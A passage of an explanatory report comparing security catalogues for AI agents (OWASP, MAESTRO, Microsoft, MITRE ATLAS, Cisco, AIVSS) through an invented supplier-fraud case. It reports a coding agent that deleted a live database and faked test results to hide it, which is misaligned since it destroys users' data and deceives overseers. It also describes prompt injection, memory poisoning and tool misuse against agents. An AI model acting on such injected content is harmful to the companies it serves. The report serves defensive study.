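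OWASP describes MAESTRO as an extension of STRIDE, an older threat-modelling checklist whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. OWASP chose not to build its own guide on MAESTRO, partly because a formal method can put off newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers traditional software and machine-learning threats that the guide leaves out. OWASP still recommends that teams consider MAESTRO. Huang is also a core contributor to the OWASP guide, so the two projects are not really rivals.

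Layers are most useful for deciding who should fix a problem. In many companies one team runs the servers, another manages the data and a third writes the agent's code, so a finding in layer 2 has an obvious owner. The accounts-payable fraud is harder to assign. The email arrives from the ecosystem, the model accepts its claim, the framework saves the number, the data store keeps it unchanged, and a month later the framework sends it to the bank. Every component may have worked as intended. The failure lies in what one layer accepted from another, so inspecting each layer on its own could miss it. MAESTRO has a cross-layer category for such attacks, but a team still has to trace the attack's path itself.

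### By failure mode: Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft sorts problems by how the system fails and divides the failures in two ways. The first division is between security and safety. A security failure causes a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example when an attacker alters what the agent is trying to do. A safety failure concerns the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society. Microsoft's example is a system that gives some users worse service than others without being told to. The accounts-payable agent would fail this way if it answered large suppliers promptly and left small ones waiting.

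The second division is between novel and existing failures. Novel failures are unique to agents. They include faults in the flow of messages between agents, such as those between the accounts-payable agent and the dispute agent. Existing failures, such as bias and hallucination, have already appeared in other AI systems but matter more in agents because they are more likely or do more damage.

The two divisions make a grid of four cells, which helps a company decide who should look at a problem and whether it can reuse earlier work. A security team might take one half of the grid and AI ethics staff the other. A company that already tests its chatbots for hallucinations could adapt those tests for agents, but it would probably have to write new ones for a novel failure.

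Microsoft defines security failures by their effects and does not require an attacker, so the line between safety and security is not always clear. For example, the misread digit in a genuine email is a kind of hallucination, which safety teams would usually handle, but it also damages the integrity of the company's records and may leave exactly the same false note as the fraud.

The grid also leaves out the order of events. Microsoft had to add a separate case study to show how one failure leads to another. In it, an attacker corrupts an agent's memory and uses that memory to steal data. The taxonomy lists the effects of failures separately, so a reader can distinguish a failure, such as a false note, from its effect, such as lost money, but still needs a narrative to see how the two are connected.

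### By attacker's path: MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Its main display is a matrix in which each column is a tactic, an intermediate aim of the attacker, and lists the techniques that serve it. Some techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific versions. ATLAS also includes case studies, which describe particular attacks as sequences of techniques, and mitigations, which are countermeasures against the techniques.

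The matrix lists the 16 tactics in this order: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, AI model access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, AI attack staging, command and control, exfiltration (taking data out) and impact. In MITRE (2026), the data file behind the matrix, 14 of these have a reference to a matching ATT&CK tactic. The exceptions are AI model access and AI attack staging (preparing an attack on a particular model). The order only roughly follows the sequence of an attack. AI attack staging comes thirteenth, after collection, although some of it can take place offline before the victim notices anything.

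Release 2026.07 contains 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Published totals differ because some writers add the two together. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, gives 170 techniques for what appears to be a slightly earlier release, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The catalogue has grown quickly. In September 2025 MITRE ATLAS listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, and by that November Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gave the number of techniques as 84. The sixteenth tactic, lateral movement, dates from October 2025. In describing it, MITRE notes that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

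The agent techniques of September 2025 draw on the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source project Zenity had already published. They cover several stages of an attack. An attacker can study an agent's configuration to learn which tools it has, take credentials from that configuration, or change it to weaken the agent's safeguards. AML.T0080, context poisoning, has one sub-technique for stored memory and another for long-running conversation threads. AML.T0086 covers sending data out through the agent's own tools.

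In the accounts-payable case, an attack path would begin well before the email. The attacker finds out who the company's suppliers are (reconnaissance) and sets up a convincing address (resource development). The email gets the attacker's text into the system (initial access), the agent acts on it (execution) and the false note remains (persistence). A month later the agent pays, which ATLAS would count as impact. MITRE's definition of that tactic includes business processes that "can look fine" although someone has altered them to benefit the attacker.

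Laying out an attack's path helps defenders decide where to interrupt it. In early 2026, researchers at MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. They looked for "chokepoint" techniques, the ones attackers rely on, because blocking one can stop several attacks. In the supplier fraud, the obvious chokepoint is when the agent saves an unconfirmed account number. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* mentions a more everyday benefit. Once a finding has a technique number, other teams can look up the same attack and its countermeasures instead of treating the finding as an isolated incident.

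Every tactic definition in the data file begins with "The adversary is", so ATLAS doesn't naturally cover the misread digit, which involved no adversary. A defender could also map every step of the fraud without asking whether an agent that reads strangers' emails needs to be able to pay bills.

Some older terms also fit agents awkwardly. ATLAS defines execution as getting attacker-controlled code to run, yet it lists prompt injection under that tactic. This makes some sense for a language model, because text can direct the system much as code would. But a security analyst looking for a malicious program will find only an ordinary-looking email.

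### A combined scheme: Cisco's framework

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, try to combine several of these principles. They argue that each existing catalogue covers only part of the field. Like ATLAS, their framework separates what an attacker wants from how the attacker pursues it. It has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Procedures, the exact tools and steps of a particular attack, form a further level below these, but the framework does not list them because they change too fast.

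Cisco adds a second component for harmful content, with 25 categories that include scams, hate speech and unauthorised medical advice. This covers part of what Microsoft calls safety. Cisco also has separate lists of 14 threats to MCP and 22 to the supply chain, both linked to the main framework. Linking security and safety is useful for testing, because attackers often use a technique from one category to cause a harm in the other. Chang and colleagues suggest checking whether each way of getting round a model's safeguards can make it produce each kind of harmful content.

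The design also follows the life cycle of an AI system, from collecting data to responding to incidents, and covers images, audio and other inputs besides text. A company could therefore use one scheme for its agent, its chatbot and the model files it downloads. A list dedicated to agents was still to come when the report appeared.

Combining the principles did not remove the overlaps. The framework lists each technique under one objective and numbers it accordingly. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. For example, they place prompt injection between agents under goal hijacking, but say that attackers can also use it to steal data or gain privileges. Detection evasion is listed under supply chain compromise, although it can help with nearly every other objective. ATLAS is more flexible because its data file can link one technique to several tactics. The use of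 an agent's tools (AML.T0053), for instance, appears under execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement.

In the accounts-payable example, the company could use Cisco's scheme to classify the email as goal hijacking and the false assurance that the account is "verified" as misinformation. This captures more than a purely technical list would, but it leaves the company with two labels for one fraud, and someone has to explain how they are connected.

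### The supplier fraud in five catalogues

The table below applies each catalogue's definitions to the three main events in the fraud. The case is invented, so these placements are interpretations, and another analyst might choose differently.

| Catalogue | The agent reads the forged email | The agent saves the account number as "verified" | The agent pays a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
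| OWASP threat list | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation | T1 Memory Poisoning | T2 Tool Misuse |
| MAESTRO | Agent Ecosystem, then Foundation Models | Data Operations | Agent Frameworks; cross-layer for the attack as a whole |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Security failure, existing | Security failure (memory poisoning), probably existing | An effect of the earlier failures |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection (execution) | AML.T0080.000, poisoned memory (persistence) | AML.T0053, use of the agent's tools (execution, privilege escalation), then impact |

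No catalogue has a specific entry that covers the whole fraud. MAESTRO's cross-layer category comes closest, but it would also cover many other attacks. The catalogues agree most on the saved note. Memory poisoning is the natural label for it in every catalogue except MAESTRO, which records only where the note is stored. They differ more on the email and the payment.

The email is hard to classify because it contains no command, only the false claim that the finance department has checked the account. An analyst could reasonably say that no prompt injection took place and that the agent simply relied on a false statement. ATLAS has a phishing technique, but it mainly covers deceiving people. The saved note is hard to classify for the same reason. OWASP defines memory poisoning as introducing "malicious or false data", which clearly includes a wrong account number, but the tests MITRE suggests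 for poisoned memory involve planting malicious instructions or preferences. A tester who followed that wording closely might never try a plain false fact. A filter that looks for commands in incoming email would also miss the supplier fraud.

The catalogues also disagree about whether anyone exceeded their authority when the payment was made. T2, like ASI02, covers an agent that stays within its permissions, as the accounts-payable agent did, since the company allowed it to make payments. ATLAS also lists the use of an agent's tools under privilege escalation, which means gaining higher permissions. This fits the attacker, who had no access to the company's bank account and now effectively has some. Both descriptions fit a confused deputy. The choice matters because someone who checks only whether the agent kept to its permissions will find nothing wrong.

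A small change to the system can also move the fraud to another entry. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker uses hidden instructions to make an office copilot replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The user trusts the answer and makes the transfer, so OWASP files this under T15, human manipulation. If the copilot made the transfer itself with a banking tool, tool misuse would be the better label, even though the attacker, the message and the loss could be the same.

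Real incidents are also classified inconsistently, even in two documents that OWASP's agent group released in the same month. The launch announcement for the Top 10 classifies the Amazon Q compromise as tool misuse. The threat list puts it under supply chain attacks, because the attacker added a destructive prompt to the product's code repository and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update. The prompt failed to run as intended.

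The two lists differ more on the Replit incident, which the Top 10 cites under rogue agents and the threat list again puts under supply chain attacks. In the threat list, OWASP says that the coding agent hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. It blames poor separation between the test and live systems, tools that ran without isolation, and unvalidated prompts. None of these causes requires a malicious supplier, so the supply chain label is hard to explain. A company that treats the case as a rogue agent will look for better monitoring and a way to stop the agent quickly, but OWASP's list of causes suggests that it should first keep the agent away from the live database.

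## How are entries chosen, ranked and revised?

Publishers choose and rank entries mainly using expert votes, incident records, published research and red teaming (authorised attempts to make a system fail to find its weaknesses). Most catalogues use more than one of these. For its threat list, OWASP drew on work by NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, academic papers, and lists from security companies such as Precize.

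Experts can vote on a risk before it has harmed anyone, but they may overrate the risks they hear about most. Incident records show what has gone wrong, but only where someone noticed and reported it. Red teams can find weaknesses that have never caused an incident, though their results cover only the systems they had permission to attack. Researchers often show that an attack works in a laboratory long before criminals try it, and some of those attacks may never matter in practice.

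### Votes and incidents in the LLM Top 10

The latest LLM Top 10, which OWASP (2026) released on 3 August, is the clearest case of mixed evidence. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes alone. This time the project's leaders also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, they built classifiers to sort the records into categories, but only 6,639 records contained enough detail to sort, so they left out about 14%.

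The vote counted for three-quarters of each entry's ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and they did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect the decision.

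An example with invented numbers shows the effects and limits of such a weighting. Suppose the company with the accounts-payable agent scores four of its risks from 0 to 100 twice, once by a staff vote and once from its incident log. The combined score is 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

| Risk (all numbers invented) | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in emails | 90 | 10 | 70 |
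| Stolen bank credentials | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Runaway costs | 44 | 40 | 43 |
| Misread invoices | 40 | 100 | 55 |

Misread invoices come last in the vote but second in the combined ranking. Hidden instructions stay first despite having the lowest incident score. With these weights, incidents can change the difference between two combined scores by at most 25 points, enough to overcome a vote gap of up to about 33 points. Hidden instructions lead misread invoices by 50 points in the vote, so no number of incidents could reverse their order. Misread invoices would come first only if the company gave incidents more than about 36% of the weight.

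Both patterns appear in the real list. Prompt injection stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. Misinformation, which covers false or unsupported output that people or software then rely on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls this the widest gap on the list. Misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh because it ranked so low in the vote.

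The vote and the record matched on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second, and on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, the risk of running up excessive computing costs, rose from tenth to sixth. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the entry to cover more cases. A risk can therefore fall in rank without shrinking if others move above it.

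Invicti suggests that practitioners underrated misinformation because they were thinking of chatbots rather than agents. The choice of databases may also explain part of the gap. Vulnerability databases list product flaws, many of which nobody has exploited, while harm databases list bad outcomes and so are more likely to include false answers. A different mix of databases could have produced a different ranking.

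### Is prompt injection well defended or overrated?

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection records to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working. This explanation is plausible, but the count isn't enough to confirm it, because there would also be few records if the risk were overrated.

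The count might also be low for other reasons. A prompt injection that ends in a data leak could be filed as sensitive information disclosure, as EchoLeak might be. Vulnerability databases are designed for flaws in particular products, whereas prompt injection comes from how language models work in general. Some victims may never discover that a hidden instruction caused the damage.

The defence effect is also hard to reconcile with other views held by OWASP's leaders. They advise designers to assume that the model will be fooled, and Wilson says that attackers improve their techniques faster than models learn to detect them. If defences are keeping the count down, the effective ones are probably limits on what a fooled model can do. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet leaks are common in the same record. OWASP would need to show that companies defend against prompt injection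 more successfully than they defend against leaks.

Better data could separate the two explanations:

| Measurement | If the risk is well defended | If the risk is overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, including blocked ones | Many attempts, few successes | Few serious attempts, or many that could do little harm |
| Tests with the defences switched off | Successful attacks and serious harm rise sharply | Little changes |
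| Similar companies with weaker defences | Many more incidents | About as few incidents |
| Incidents sorted again by their first cause | The count stays low where defences are strong | The count stays low everywhere |

The company with the accounts-payable agent could collect some of this itself by counting the malicious emails its filter stops each month, then sending the same emails to a copy of the agent with a fake bank account and no filter. The filter is useful if the copy pays the attacker, but if the copy never does, the company may be spending too much on the filter.

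Microsoft reports that injection through outside content remained its red-team testers' most reliable way into an agent. This makes it hard to call prompt injection overrated, but it also counts against the idea that strong defences explain most of the gap. Poor detection and inconsistent filing may matter at least as much.

### The order of the Agentic Top 10

It is unclear whether incident data affected the order of the Agentic Top 10. Sotiropoulos and colleagues credit the list to hundreds of experts, and the incidents they cite illustrate particular entries. A formal weighting like the LLM list's seems unlikely, because Wilson describes the 2026 LLM edition as the project's first with enough data for one.

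Expert judgement also doesn't produce a stable order. Another OWASP group, which develops a scoring system for flaws in agents, published its own list of ten core risks. OWASP says that the Agentic Top 10 is largely based on that list and that experts' views of severity determined its order. The scoring group puts tool misuse first and goal manipulation last, but the Agentic Top 10 puts goal hijacking first.

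In December 2025 the scoring group surveyed its contributors, which produced a third ranking. Contributors rated access control violations highest, with goal manipulation close behind. Cascading failures, third on the group's own list, came near the bottom. The average scores for the ten risks differed by no more than 31% of the available range, so the contributors saw no large differences in severity.

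A designer therefore has little reason to fix an ASI03 problem before an ASI06 problem just because ASI03 has the lower number. For the accounts-payable agent, memory poisoning could easily be the most urgent entry, even though it is sixth in the Agentic Top 10.

### Maturity labels in ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS does not rank its techniques. Since September 2025 its data file has instead given each technique a maturity label, which describes the evidence that the technique works:

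- *Feasible* means that researchers have shown it working in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

By these definitions, the exercise in which Zenity's researchers planted false bank details in Copilot is evidence for "demonstrated", while a criminal stealing money the same way would be evidence for "realized".

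Incident counts may fall as companies get better at stopping an attack, but the "realized" label remains because it rests on evidence that someone once used the attack. However, the labels don't measure how often an attack happens or how much harm it does. One minor incident is enough for "realized", while an attack that could empty a company's bank account might still be only "feasible". A tester could reasonably start with the realized techniques, but would still have to consider how much harm each one could do to the system being tested.

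### Microsoft's revision of June 2026

Microsoft based the first version of its taxonomy largely on predictions. Its red team interviewed practitioners, modelled threats with other companies and drew on its own early experience with agents. The revised version adds seven failure modes, and Microsoft gives four reasons for the update.

The first is the rapid spread of open-source agent software, especially OpenClaw, which appeared in January 2026. It gathered more than 336,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and more than 2,100 agents appeared within 48 hours of its release. A security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. One of them, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker run code on a victim's computer after a single click. Within a week, more than 1,800 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet were leaking access keys and other credentials.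 OpenClaw's add-on marketplace also contained 336 malicious plugins, including some that posed as trading bots and stole credentials.

Microsoft's second reason is the growth of MCP. In 2025, 99 CVEs appeared for MCP-related software, and tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, went from a theoretical risk to one that attackers could exploit.

The third is that companies began using agents that look at a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard, which the first version barely covered. The fourth is a year of red-team work on deployed agents, which confirmed some of Microsoft's predictions, disproved others and revealed failures that nobody had expected.

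The numbers for OpenClaw and MCP show that the problems were real, but they are a poor way to compare these products' risk with that of others, because popular software attracts more researchers, who find more flaws. The 512 vulnerabilities also come from a single audit, and the total does not separate trivial flaws from serious ones. The exposed credentials and malicious plugins are stronger evidence, because an attacker could use the credentials immediately and someone had already built the plugins to do harm.

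The seven new failure modes are:

- *Agentic supply chain compromise*: a plugin, prompt template or other outside component carries plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- *Goal hijacking*: instructions that seem to fit the task quietly redirect the agent's final goal, without giving the attacker full control of the agent.
- *Inter-agent trust escalation*: a compromised agent falsely claims an identity or permission, and the agent coordinating the work believes it.
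- *Computer use agent visual attack*: something on the screen, such as text too small for a person to read, gives the agent hidden instructions.
- *Session context contamination*: material that an attacker introduces early in a session biases later steps, although no single step looks suspicious.
- *MCP and plugin abuse*: an attacker exploits the way these protocols work, for example by using a malicious server to override a trusted one.
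- *Capability or architecture disclosure*: the agent reveals details such as its tools' names or the conditions that trigger human approval, which help an attacker plan the next step.

OWASP had already listed goal hijacking and supply chain vulnerabilities in December 2025, so two publishers now agree that these modes deserve separate entries. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because members of Microsoft's red team reviewed OWASP's list. The new modes also overlap. For example, a malicious MCP server with a poisoned tool description could count as supply chain compromise, MCP abuse or both.

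The disclosure entry shows how testing can change opinions about a risk's severity. Microsoft says that when a chatbot reveals its standing instructions, the harm is mostly to the company's reputation. In an agent, the same leak can help someone plan an attack. If the accounts-payable agent tells a supplier that payments below £5,000 need no approval, a fraudster knows to send invoices for £4,900.

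### New entries, old numbers

Publishers differ on when a new problem needs a new entry. Microsoft added seven entries, while OWASP added none to the 2026 LLM Top 10. OWASP put instructions hidden in images or audio under prompt injection, for example, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. Because the list is also limited to ten entries, each addition would have meant removing or merging an old one.

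Supply chain attacks show how hard it can be to decide whether a risk is new. Microsoft treats them as a new failure mode because a component can now change an agent's behaviour through ordinary language while its code stays intact. OWASP's document is inconsistent. Version 1.1 expanded its threat list from 15 entries to 17, and one of the two additions was supply chain compromise (T17). But the accompanying text still says of supply chain risks that "we have not introduced a new threat or vulnerability", because the LLM Top 10 already covers them. That sentence is probably left over from the first version, and a reader who saw only that passage would not know to look for T17.

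When an entry's number depends on its rank, revisions can also change what the number means. Respan traces the numbers through three editions of the LLM Top 10. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. The Agentic Top 10 still uses the 2025 numbering. A test report that lists only "LLM06: passed" could mislead an auditor a year later, so Respan advises testers to record the edition as well. OWASP's threat list avoids this problem because its entries are not ranked and new threats go at the end, so T1 is still memory poisoning.

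### Scoring a single flaw

A rank applies to a whole class of risks across many systems, so it does not show how serious one flaw in one product is. Security teams usually measure the severity of a single flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could exploit them and how much damage would follow.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts that score for agents. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). Its central idea is that an agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw more harmful. A database flaw in a passive reporting tool might expose records, but an agent with the same flaw could also interpret the records and email them to a competitor.

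The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS score, then rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. The ratings below are one possible assessment of the accounts-payable agent.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without a person's consent | 1.0 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
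| Language | Plain language drives its plans and tool use | 1.0 |
| Context | Bases decisions on many signals from its surroundings | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | May act very differently on the same input | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 1.0 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles as it runs | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | Works within a complex group of agents | 0.5 |
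| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | 0.0 |

The factors add up to 6.0. The assessor also needs a threat multiplier, which is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two so close together because an attack written in plain language needs little work to turn from a demonstration into a real one. The formulas are:

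Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Suppose the flaw is that the agent saves unconfirmed bank details, and that its CVSS score is 5.8. A real assessor would calculate a new score, but this one is taken from OWASP's example of memory manipulation, in which an employee poisons the document store of a public relations agent. The gap to 10 is 4.2, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 2.44. With no effective defences, the mitigation factor is 1, and the final score is 8.2, which is in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9). OWASP's public relations agent has a factor total of 7.5 and scores 8.9.

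The mitigation factor falls to 0.83 for partial defences and 0.67 for strong ones that the company has tested and can reliably enforce. Strong defences would reduce the accounts-payable score to 5.5 ("medium"). OWASP calls the 0.67 limit provisional. Its developers agreed on the figure and plan to adjust it when companies report how well their defences work, so the formula still depends partly on expert judgement.

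The formula can also undervalue an important control. If a person had to approve every payment, the autonomy rating would drop from 1 to 0, but the score would fall only from 8.2 to 7.8. The drop is small because all ten factors have equal weight, even though OWASP's guidance identifies persistence, context and opacity as the most important for memory manipulation. The assessor could also count the approval step as a mitigation, but that would credit one control twice.

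The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it raises the scores of seemingly minor flaws the most. In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 but a final score of 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the original flaw would do little to reduce the risk.

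The system is less useful for separating flaws that are already serious. OWASP's ten worked examples all assume weak defences or none, and seven are rated "critical" and three "high". OWASP warns users not to average scores or treat a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4, since both are critical. A company with several critical findings would need another way to decide which to fix first, such as how much money the agent can move before anyone notices.

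## What does least agency ask for beyond least privilege?

OWASP's advice to restrict an agent's autonomy, tools or memory extends least privilege, an older rule that a program should have only the access rights its task needs. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

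*Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of university course slides, reprints the passage along with its reasons for least privilege. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. It also limits how many privileged programs interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves investigators fewer programs to check after a misuse.

Under this rule, the accounts-payable agent could read the supplier mailbox but not delete messages, and query the invoice database but not edit it. It could still pay bills, because that is its job, and paying bills is the only financial permission the supplier fraud requires.

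### Permitted actions, harmful results

A permission usually covers one kind of action on one resource, whatever the purpose. Pomaranski's *Excessive agency vs. least agency* gives the example of an agent with permission to send email. The agent can use that permission to send a user's meeting notes to a colleague or to send a different message to everyone in the address book, and a check on access rights would allow both.

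The problem grows when an agent combines permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a reported attack in which an instruction in a public code repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. The agent was allowed to read the private code and to write to the public repository, and the harm came only from doing one after the other. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which introduces the AI developer's security guide for companies, also warns that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

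*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) adds two ways in which an agent's influence can exceed its own access rights. An agent may be unable to open a sensitive file but able to approve someone else's request to open it. It may also influence other agents that have permissions it lacks. For example, the dispute agent has no access to the bank, but it can affect who gets paid if the accounts-payable agent acts on its replies. A review of the dispute agent's own permissions would not reveal this influence.

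Models do not reliably resist attacks when these limits are missing. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two agent designs, using 100 harmless requests, each paired with five malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases on average when the agent chose its steps one at a time, and in 79.05% when it first wrote a plan. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, which the paper attributes to their skill at following complex instructions. The attacks were carefully crafted, so the figures show what a determined attacker might achieve rather than how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

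### Three kinds of excess

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the risk of giving a model more power than its task needs to three causes:

- *Excessive functionality*: the agent has tools or functions it does not need. A developer wants an agent to read documents, but the chosen plugin can also change and delete them.
- *Excessive permissions*: the tool's account has more rights than it needs in another system. A tool meant to read a database logs in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records.
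- *Excessive autonomy*: the agent can take a high-impact action without any independent check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking the user.

The definition applies regardless of why the model went wrong. A hallucination and a prompt injection can both lead to the same deletion, and removing the delete function prevents it in either case.

OWASP illustrates all three causes with an assistant that summarises a person's email. Its plugin can also send messages, and a malicious email contains instructions for the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The developer could choose a plugin that only reads mail, log in with read-only access, or require the user to press "send" on each message. The first two fixes are familiar forms of least privilege, while the third leaves the agent's access unchanged but prevents it from using that access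 unsupervised. OWASP also recommends logging and rate limiting, but says that these only reduce the damage.

Such excess often comes from convenience. Pomaranski points out that a ready-made email connector may include the ability to send, and a team in a hurry may not remove it. Excessive agency ranked eighth in OWASP's first LLM list and later rose to third, which Pomaranski links to the growing number of systems that can call tools and run commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition still gives the same three causes.

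### Autonomy as something to justify

HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) paraphrases the Agentic Top 10's principle of least agency as giving agents no more autonomy than the business problem justifies. Pomaranski describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), from the identity-software company Auth0, describes autonomy as "a feature that should be earned, not a default setting".

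Other versions of least agency are closer to least privilege. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* advises companies to "grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task", which closely resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's principle. Pomaranski reports that Anthropic's guide gives examples such as a database tool that can only read and an email summariser that can't send or delete. Both are examples of least privilege, but the guide goes further by also limiting how often and where an agent may use each tool.

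Auth0 puts more weight on consent. It interprets least agency to mean that a person with permission to remove team members can do so with one click, but an agent with the same permission needs a person's approval for each removal. Its reasons are that agents act at machine speed, can misread ambiguous instructions and are vulnerable to prompt injection.

Human checks on access have precedents. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. They also recommended that some protections require two keys held by different people. Least agency adds the question of whether a program should be making a given decision at all, which their principles do not cover. This question matters much more when a model chooses the steps. Designers consider it before assigning permissions, and they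 may conclude that ordinary software would be enough.

### What a designer can cut

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to agents at five levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which values the model may pass to it, how much data comes back, and how much authority a second agent receives. A designer following least agency can also limit the agent's memory, the number of steps it takes, how long its access lasts, and the actions it may take without approval. The designer can also decide not to use an agent.

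The table applies these cuts to the accounts-payable agent one at a time. In the original fraud, a forged email supplies a new account number, the agent saves it as "verified", and a month later it pays a genuine invoice to that account.

| What the designer limits | Before | After | Effect on the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an agent | The model decides whom to pay | Ordinary software pays invoices that match the company's records; the model handles disputes | Stops the payment |
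| Tools | The banking tool can pay any account | The tool can pay only accounts that finance staff have registered | Stops the payment |
| Arguments | The model supplies the payee, account number and amount | The model supplies an invoice number, and software looks up the rest in controlled records | Stops the payment |
| Data | The agent reads every email | The agent reads only emails that quote an open invoice number | Stops the email, unless the attacker knows such a number |
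| Memory | The agent keeps free-text notes on anything | The notes can't hold bank details | Stops the false note |
| Steps | The agent runs until the model reports that it has finished | The agent gets ten tool calls and one payment per invoice | None, because the fraud needs only one payment |
| Duration | The bank credentials never expire | Each credential expires after 15 minutes | None, because the agent pays during a legitimate task |
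| Delegation | The dispute agent gets the whole case and can request payments | It gets one invoice, with read-only access | None on this payment, but the false number spreads less easily |
| Approval | The agent pays without asking | Someone in finance approves each change of account | Stops the payment if that person checks with the supplier |

The limits on steps, duration and delegation protect against other attacks. A cap on steps stops a runaway agent from making thousands of calls, and a short-lived credential is of little use to a thief who finds it a week later. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent delegate only part of its authority and that all its helpers share one limit. Otherwise an agent with a £5,000 spending limit could ask ten helpers to spend £5,000 each.

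Some of the restrictions that work are easier to get around than others. Restricting memory doesn't help if the attacker sends the false account number with a fake invoice, because the agent can use it in the same session. Restricting the tool or its arguments is harder to get around, unless the agent can edit the records that the software checks. In that case, the attacker only has to get the false account number into those records.

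This company could replace the agent with ordinary software for payments and lose little, since matching an invoice to a purchase and a registered account follows fixed rules. A fixed program would handle many disputes badly, because suppliers explain their complaints in their own words. The company could therefore keep a model for disputes and remove its ability to make payments.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* also recommends comparing the plans that would do the job and choosing the one that needs the least authority, before trimming that plan's permissions. Another of its principles is that information in the agent's context can inform a decision but cannot authorise it, so the word "verified" in a note could not authorise a payment.

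Several restrictions on an agent can together block different parts of an attack. Pomaranski describes a demonstration by ThreatLocker, the security company she works for, in which an email attachment tells an agent to read files outside its folder, package them with an unapproved program and send them to an outside address. Access rights block the reading, a limit on tools blocks the program, and a network rule blocks the sending, while the agent still completes its legitimate task. ThreatLocker used its own products and chose the attack, so the demonstration is better as an illustration of the idea than as a measure of how well the restrictions protect.

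### Rules about combinations

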